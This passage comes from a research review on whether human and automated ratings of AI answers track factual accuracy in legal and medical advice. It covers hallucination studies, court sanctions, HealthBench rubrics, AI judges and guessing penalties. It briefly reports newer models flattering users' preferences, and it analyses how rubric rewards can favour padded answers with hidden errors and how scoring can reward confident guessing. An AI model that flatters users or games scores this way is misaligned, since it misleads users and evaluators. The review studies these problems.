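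A rule can also be good law in one place but irrelevant in another. LLRX reports a test that gave 2024 models the same legal problems for different cities and found hallucinations in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These figures include every kind of error, so they don't show how often a model applied another place's law. But they suggest that readers in Sydney had more reason to doubt the answers than readers in Los Angeles, and the tone of the answers would not have revealed this. LLRX also cites a study of 2023 models that found no correlation between how confident a legal answer sounded and whether it was right.

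### Lay people's confidence in legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, compared people's reactions to legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers. The researchers wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modeled on real ones from an online forum. GPT-4o answered every question, and three lawyers each answered those in their own specialty. Participants saw one answer to each question, nine from the model and nine from lawyers. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 on whether they would feel confident acting on it, so the scores measure intended reliance rather than liking.

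| Experiment | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, 50 people | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source named, 50 people | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeated with 78 new people | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants didn't know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, both in the first experiment and in the repeat. The differences were small on a 9-point scale but fairly consistent from person to person. If they followed a bell curve, about 71% of people in the first experiment and 64% in the repeat gave ChatGPT's answers the higher average rating.

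Naming the source removed most of the gap. The lawyers' average was 0.56 points higher in the group that knew who had written the advice, and ChatGPT's was 0.19 points higher. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people felt they ought to trust a lawyer over a machine. But the evidence for this change is weak, because it comes from two groups of 50 and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Learning that a model had written the advice didn't seem to put people off.

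In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from a chatbot, they would rank the two correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some people in the hidden-source groups may therefore have suspected they were reading a chatbot's advice and still felt confident acting on it.

ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, and scored as harder to read on a measure based on word and sentence length, so neither length nor readability explains its advantage. In the GPT-3 study of medical advice, by contrast, participants found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people in the legal study may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they haven't tested this. The lawyers also tended to hedge, which may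 have made people less confident about acting on their advice.

The main limitation is that Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether any of the advice was correct, so the experiments can't show that people preferred wrong advice or failed to notice errors. The published examples give some reason for concern. In one, a user's father had got stuck on a speed bump and received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and explained that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road, which fits the story. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking the traffic orders for a particular road. If the lawyer was right, ChatGPT had described the wrong offence, and a participant who saw only its answer couldn't have known.

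Another user wrote that the council had rejected a planned metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that rules about color or material apply only in special cases, such as a conservation area or a listed building. ChatGPT's advice might suit someone in a conservation area, but it didn't mention that the answer depended on whether the property was in one.

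Evidence on ratings is thinner in law than in medicine, where several studies compared lay ratings with clinicians' assessments of the same answers. Schneiders and colleagues have published all 36 answers. Independent lawyers could grade them without knowing the source, and researchers could compare those grades with the existing ratings. Eighteen questions would be too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show whether the most trusted answers included serious mistakes.

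### Error rates in legal research tools

Commercial research tools should make fewer mistakes than a general chatbot because they search a legal database first and give the results to a language model. Before 2024, vendors made strong claims for this approach. LexisNexis, for example, promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024 with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but lacked citations for its main points.

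| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| Average length | 219 words | 350 words | 175 words |

GPT-4, which had no database to search and was told not to hedge, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The commercial tools did better, but Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate down largely by not answering. Hallucinations appeared in 46% of its complete answers, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

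Westlaw's longer answers also gave it more chances to be wrong. If errors occur evenly throughout the text, cutting its answers to the length of Lexis+ AI's would lower its error rate from 44% to about 30%. So length could explain a little over half of the gap between the two tools. Voters on public comparison sites tend to reward length, and if lawyers do too, they might prefer the tool that makes more errors.

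The study led to a dispute over which Thomson Reuters product Magesh and colleagues should have tested. Their first version covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides by the company's own lawyers, so it was a poor choice for questions about court decisions. Magesh and colleagues say Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the first results came out. In the later test, AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which partly supports the objection to the original choice, but it also hallucinated almost twice as often.

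Magesh and colleagues also disagreed with vendors about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis's promise holds in a narrow sense if every link leads to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case decided by another judge. Under their broader definition, that is a hallucination. This definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs a source that supports the argument, but it means the 17% and 33% are not rates of invented cases.

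The questions were also harder than those in typical legal research. About a third concerned law that varied by place or had changed over time, and another 11% contained a false assumption. But hallucination rates were only slightly lower on general questions, including some from bar exam preparation. The tools did best on the questions with false assumptions, though these were the only ones where a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct. Legal experts on the research team graded the answers. Another grader, working independently with written instructions, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

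These figures describe products from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. LLRX summarizes a later comparison by the testing company Vals AI, which used tools from July 2025. ChatGPT with web search was accurate 80% of the time, three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack) scored 78% to 81%, and lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of the law in many states. Vals didn't test the Lexis or Westlaw tools, so its results can't show how much those have improved.

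The lawyers also made errors, scoring 69%, so a client who preferred an AI answer to a lawyer's could often have been right to do so, at least on this test. The results also suggest that access to sources matters more than whether a tool is sold to lawyers. But an average score doesn't show how serious the errors were, and a lawyer's mistake may be easier to notice if the lawyer admits to being unsure.

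### Better writing and more inventions

Randomized trials have graded law students' finished work, such as memos and letters, instead of a model's answers. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first of these trials, in which some students had GPT-4 and the graders didn't know who had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

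Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources first. They had 127 students complete six assignments, some with one of the tools and some without AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results from an earlier version of the paper.

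| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, in four of six assignments | about 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Reduction in time, in five of six assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in all the students' work | 11 | 3 |

The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organized and more professional writing. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students analyzed a single document they already had.

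Students' work improved more with o1-preview than with Vincent AI, but it also contained more hallucinations (11 versus 3). Some of the improvement with o1-preview was substantive, as it deepened the legal analysis in three of the six assignments. If the students divided their work evenly among the three conditions, each condition would have produced about 254 assignments. That would mean one hallucination for every 23 assignments with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent AI. The difference between the tools is uncertain, though. If both were equally prone to hallucinate, and each hallucination occurred independently, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time.

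Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, so the tool's database seems to have prevented it from adding any. Its maker and OpenAI provided free access but didn't fund the study. These trials come closer to testing whether good writing and accuracy go together than the experiments with lay people do, because they measured both. They can't show whether graders who missed an invented case gave the work a higher mark, because that would require comparing the marks for those assignments with the rest.

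A newer trial suggests that the timing of AI help matters. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes an experiment that four University of Minnesota professors published in April 2026. About 100 students summarized an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources, half of them using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini users wrote better summaries and did better on a second memo, which everyone wrote without AI. All the students then had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini, and many of the memos got slightly worse.

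The first result is reassuring because it suggests that the students had understood the material and not just copied a fluent summary. One simple explanation for the last result is that people under time pressure accept changes they haven't checked, though the trial can't confirm it. Using AI was more likely to lower the quality of stronger students' work, while the weakest students' work improved. The reviewer who wrote the account had commented on a draft of the study.

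### Invented authorities in court

The first well-known case of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, lawyers with only a limited research subscription used ChatGPT to defend a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their submission cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and contained invented quotations. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

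Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith by standing behind the cases instead of correcting the record, so the fine was for more than the original mistake.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Most involve false citations, but Charlotin's database also covers other AI-generated material, such as invented evidence. A case normally qualifies only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content, though Charlotin also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

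The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, and only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. The total also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings use AI without any problem. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

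The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that rate, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, but the final count will probably be higher because some decisions enter the database late. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, and at least 33 of those must have come from earlier quarters.

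Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. A November 2026 analysis of academic references is consistent with that explanation. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the newest models almost never cite academic sources that don't exist. But they approve of users' preferences more often than older models did, so a lawyer who asks for support for a weak argument may still get too much encouragement.

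Courts also catch some errors more easily than others, so counts of caught errors don't show how often models make each kind. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) summarizes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. If models invented and misdescribed cases equally often, but courts caught 80% of the invented cases and 40% of the misdescribed ones, the data would still contain twice as many invented cases.

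Some judges don't count misdescribed cases when they decide on a penalty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints part of a New York ruling that fined a lawyer $2,500. The judge counted a citation as fabricated only if he couldn't find the case by name, or if the case wasn't at the location cited and was irrelevant to the lawyer's argument. He didn't count cases on the right topic whose holdings she had completely misstated, although he called such citations "grossly misleading". The Westlaw tool's use of *Robers* would not have counted as fabricated by this standard.

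A model can also invent the facts of a case. In September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief in a murder appeal that contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. Khaleej Times' *Lawyer fined $5,000 after filing ChatGPT-made fake testimony in murder case* (2026) reports that he had given ChatGPT a transcript and other material from the trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary". Although the model had the right documents, he evidently still needed to check its output against them.

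Other lawyers relied on AI to check AI's work. In a New York trademark case, a judge found that 14 of the 60 cases in a brief didn't exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations despite warnings, the judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that he filed the new version without reviewing it, and the judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

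These cases show failures to check citations, but there is no record of how highly the lawyers rated the drafts or whether plainer answers would have made them more careful. A lawyer may cite an invented case because it looks convincing, because of a deadline, or because nobody at the firm read the brief.

Court filings also get more scrutiny than most legal advice. The other side has a strong reason to look up every citation, and a judge may check them too. When a tenant asks a chatbot whether to move out, no opponent checks the answer, and a mistake may never reach a court or a database.

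## Methods for making scores track the truth

A preference score can follow the truth only as far as raters notice errors, so better raters can make a large difference. Wu and Aji's crowd workers seem to have noticed major errors about 19% of the time, and the more careful panel about 65%. If raters who miss an error pick the better-written answer 70% of the time, a better-written wrong answer would get 57% of the crowd's votes and 25% of the panel's.

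### Better human judgment

A vote among several ordinary raters may seem like a cheap substitute for one careful rater. The table is based on the assumptions that raters judge independently and that each wrongly objects to 10% of correct answers.

| | One rater | Majority of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers notice an error | 19% | 9% | 47% |
| Careful raters notice an error | 65% | 72% | 96% |
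| Raters object to a correct answer | 10% | 3% | 27% |

A majority vote makes crowd workers worse at catching errors, because the workers who miss an error outvote the few who notice it. Rejecting an answer whenever any worker objects catches far more errors, but it also rejects over a quarter of the correct answers, and both rules triple the cost.

Asking raters about accuracy separately from quality isn't enough either. It barely helped the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers who looked only for errors still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

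Specialists can spot mistakes that other people couldn't find even by reading carefully. But specialists often disagree with each other, as the three doctors did when they reviewed ChatGPT's drug advice.

Raters can also look things up, but this costs more. Checking a short biography cost about $4 in Min and colleagues' study, roughly ten times what Hosking and colleagues paid for checking one text. The result also depends on what a search turns up. In a student project, *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn tried to defeat four checking procedures with false claims. The strictest required the model to cite several reputable sources and the rater to find another. The claim that scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition, or paranormal knowledge of the future, still passed. An encyclopedia entry, a news article and two books by academics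 all seemed to support it.

Dunn suspects that believers in precognition use the word more than skeptics do, so a search mostly finds believers. The project can't show how often such failures happen, because Dunn designed the claim to fool the procedure and counted ambiguous support as support. But the example suggests that counting sources is a poor test when most people who write about a subject share the same mistake.

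Another approach is to show raters a second model's critique of the answer. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. The benefit depends on how many errors the model finds that the rater would miss. Suppose a rater notices 30% of errors and the model finds 50%. If they find errors independently, together they find 65%, and a better-written wrong answer's share of votes falls from 49% to 25%. If the model's finds include everything the rater would have noticed, together they find 50%, and the wrong answer gets 35% of votes.

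*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which Doddapaneni and colleagues planted flaws in good answers. Models acting as evaluators missed the drop in quality more than half the time. A critique can also raise false objections, and a rater may check less carefully after reading one that finds nothing wrong.

### Fixed criteria in HealthBench

Experts can also decide in advance what a good answer should contain, instead of rating each answer as a whole. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses this method for 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave every criterion between −10 and +10 points. A language model then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

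score = points for all the criteria met / sum of the positive points available

A result below zero counts as zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with hemophilia, a disorder that prevents normal clotting. The patient is bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure is dropping despite receiving clotting factor. The table shows four criteria, the marks for the actual answer, and the marks it would have earned if it had begun by telling the clinician to call for help.

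| Criterion | Points available | Actual answer | With a call for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 25 | | −3 | 17 |
| Score | | 0% | 68% |

The answer came from a product made by Ravichandran and colleagues' employer, so they had no reason to choose an example that made it look bad. Adding one missing sentence would have raised the score by 68 points. A rater forming a general impression could easily have missed the omission, because nothing in the answer was obviously false.

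The last criterion also shows a weakness of the method. Read literally, it awards 8 points for any specific dose, even a dangerous one. An answer that advised calling for help and gave a hundred times the right dose could get full marks on these four criteria, unless the grader objected to the dose. A full set averages about 11 criteria, so another might penalize the mistake, but only if a physician thought to write it.

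GPT-4.1, the grading model in HealthBench, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1's macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria, was 0.709.

They also analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, usually with two physicians judging the same criterion for the same answer. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but their verdicts are a rather uncertain standard for judging the grader.

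Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, since differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these problems explained only about 3% of it. Most of the criteria in this analysis concerned what the model should do, so physicians may agree more often about plain facts.

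### Errors the criteria don't cover

*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical test, objects that physicians wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria by hand, without a formal link to medical evidence. The criteria seem mostly sound, at least in HealthBench Professional, a later test based on clinicians' chats. *Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared that test's 1,135 criteria with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28 (3%). A language model did most of the matching, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand.

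How physicians combine requirements in a criterion also affects the score. Suppose a criterion gives 8 points for mentioning at least one of four warning signs. An answer that mentions one gets all 8 points, but it would get only 2 if each sign had its own 2-point criterion. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria in HealthBench Professional and regraded the same answers. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations. Splitting criteria that required everything on a list raised scores by about 19 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the wording matters more for absolute scores than for comparing models. A physician may have meant "at least one" literally, in which case the original score was right.

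Missing criteria are a more serious problem for factual correctness. Farrow and colleagues took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert a single medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, and leave the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment.

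The original and the altered answer most often got the same HealthBench score. If a tie counts as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the score didn't reflect the error at all. The original therefore scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered answer did. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance, probably in part because it averages only about two criteria per conversation.

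The criteria favored the original in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, although the clinicians agreed strongly that these could change treatment. A physician can foresee that an answer might fail to send someone to the hospital, but can't list every wrong number it might contain.

Criteria work better when they name the fact that could be wrong. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that required checking specific facts. Among the hardest pairs, the share in which both answers got the same score rose from 3.6% to 39%.

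With a criterion added for each type of error, the grader caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but each criterion specified exactly what kind of error to look for. The grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

Searching for evidence on each claim caught errors that nobody had anticipated. Farrow and colleagues applied this method to 380 pairs that had tied on the original criteria. The software picked out the planted error as a claim 88.7% of the time and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those flags were correct, and some of the original answers may well have contained mistakes.

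The search can also flag other claims in an altered answer. If those flags are independent of the planted error, about 90% of the altered answers would have at least one flag, compared with 55% of the originals. In an even mix of the two, about 62% of flagged answers would be altered. Flags are therefore too unreliable for an automatic penalty, but they could help a clinician decide where to look.

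### Automated judges

AI models already grade answers in HealthBench and in Arena's factuality ranking. They can also judge answers without being given any criteria, at a scale that would be too expensive with people. But many are swayed by fluent writing, a major weakness of human raters that they could otherwise correct for.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. Other models then judged whether each answer was correct, seeing either the answer alone or the answer with Qwen's written reasoning. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted (its false positive rate) and the share of correct answers it rejected.

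| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Correct rejected, answer only | Correct rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning misled the weaker judges, much like a fluent explanation misleads people. When asked who appears in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns", Qwen named the wrong woman and then wrote a plausible account of how she knew the band. Stronger judges could use this kind of reasoning to spot mistakes.

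They also rejected more correct answers when they saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still right more often overall with the reasoning, because most of the answers were wrong and it rejected nearly all of those. If 90% of the answers had been correct and its error rates had stayed the same, its accuracy would have fallen from 89% to 60%. Even the strong judges accepted more answers when both the answers and the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than Qwen3-8B.

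To isolate the effect of fluency, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. On one set of answers, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning and to 39.2% when they came at the end. An irrelevant remark might reasonably count as a sign that something had gone wrong, but it doesn't affect whether the answer is true. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so the results may understate what they could do if allowed to reason.

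Some tests put correctness and style in conflict. Each question in RM-Bench has a better and a worse answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), this gives nine pairings per question. In the hard pairings, the better answer has the plainer style. A judge that ignored style would do equally well on every pairing. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong answer.

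Recent judges can do much better, but style still affects them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that its judge scored 8.8 points lower on the hard pairs than on pairs with matching styles. The comparison used the same questions and answers, so the drop isn't due to harder questions.

Correcting for style can also go too far. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections improved results on the hard pairs but worsened them when the better answer was also more elaborate. A length penalty, like Arena's style control, doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding. The paper's proposed method, which adjusts parts of the reward model linked to style, mostly avoided this decline.

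JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of answers, one of them objectively correct, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the best reward models of its time chose correctly only about 64% of the time. A judge could match that score by recognizing the right answer in 28% of pairs and guessing in the rest. Part of the problem was therefore a lack of knowledge, which removing the influence of style would not have fixed.

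An AI judge may also prefer its own writing, as Arena found when it compared judges' choices with people's preferences. But this bias isn't universal. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) used a different standard, comparing judges' choices with reference labels. When one of two legal answers was the judge's own, the judges listed chose their own answer less often than the labels did.

### Credit for "I don't know"

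Replacing ratings with a test of correctness doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the test may reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining, but its instructions suggested that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

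They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. Let p be the model's probability of being correct, and let t be the confidence it should have before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence, p, is above the chosen threshold, t.

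| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence is above | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in Nature in April 2026. It compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA. Accuracy was slightly higher for o4-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

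The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that correct answers fell from 49% to 42% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but the improved version would rank lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy. The same thing happened with the other three models.

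When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at each penalty. At a penalty of zero, the rule implied that the models should never abstain, so they used the second answer to pick the better of the two. Stating the rule also helped without the method, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models were evidently still too confident, even with the penalty for a mistake stated in the instructions.

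No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A mistake about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people an elevator can carry, and people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Scoring answers only as correct, wrong or declined also leaves no category for partial doubt, as in "I think it was 1987, but check."

Models can express such doubt in words, but they do so unreliably. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. These figures imply that about 44% of answers were wrong. A reader who ignored every hedged answer would lose about 17% of the answers and reduce the error rate only to 40%.

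The models were especially poor at flagging incomplete questions. When a question didn't make clear who or what it was about, they could ask for clarification, but when they answered, they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context only 5.7% of the time. Giving credit for "I don't know" wouldn't by itself teach a model to say which person it had assumed the user meant.

### Training on checked facts

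Training a model on a score changes how the model answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on whether answers were actually correct made the model more accurate and its remaining mistakes less misleading. This works when every question has a reference answer, but medical questions that call for a long reply usually don't have one.

Developers can use HealthBench-style criteria as the reward instead. Farrow and colleagues cite two projects, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, in which this kind of training raised HealthBench scores. But they also cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who showed that this training can make answers more complete but less factually accurate.

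Suppose an answer earns points for each criterion it meets, and a model adds ten sentences to it. Each sentence has a one-in-five chance of meeting another criterion and a one-in-ten chance of containing an error that no criterion covers. On average, the longer answer meets two more criteria and contains one more error. The error doesn't lower the score, so training would favor the longer answer.

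Rewarding individual true claims avoids this problem but can create the opposite one. Like FActScore, a reward based on the share of claims that are true favors short answers. Subtracting points for false claims changes how a short answer scores relative to a more informative one, as in this comparison.

| Reward | Two claims, both true | Ten claims, nine true |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 100% | 90% |
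| True claims minus false claims | 2 | 8 |
| True claims minus 3 × false claims | 2 | 6 |
| True claims minus 9 × false claims | 2 | 0 |

A moderate penalty for false claims favors an informative answer with one false claim over a short answer with none. A heavy penalty reverses that preference, which may be right if the false claim is about a drug dose. Any reward that counts true claims also encourages padding with obvious facts, so developers would need a separate measure of whether the claims help answer the question. They could reward an answer for covering what physicians consider important and penalize it for errors found by using search to check each claim.

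The search would have to be much more reliable than the one Farrow and colleagues tested. Suppose the checker wrongly flags a true claim with probability q, and a claim scores 1 point if it isn't flagged and loses L points if it is. Including the true claim scores 1 − q − qL on average, which is positive only if q is below 1/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the model scores higher by leaving out any true claim that the checker would wrongly flag more than 25% of the time. With a penalty of 9, the limit is 10%. A checker that wrongly flags recent studies as invented could therefore train a medical model to stop citing new research.
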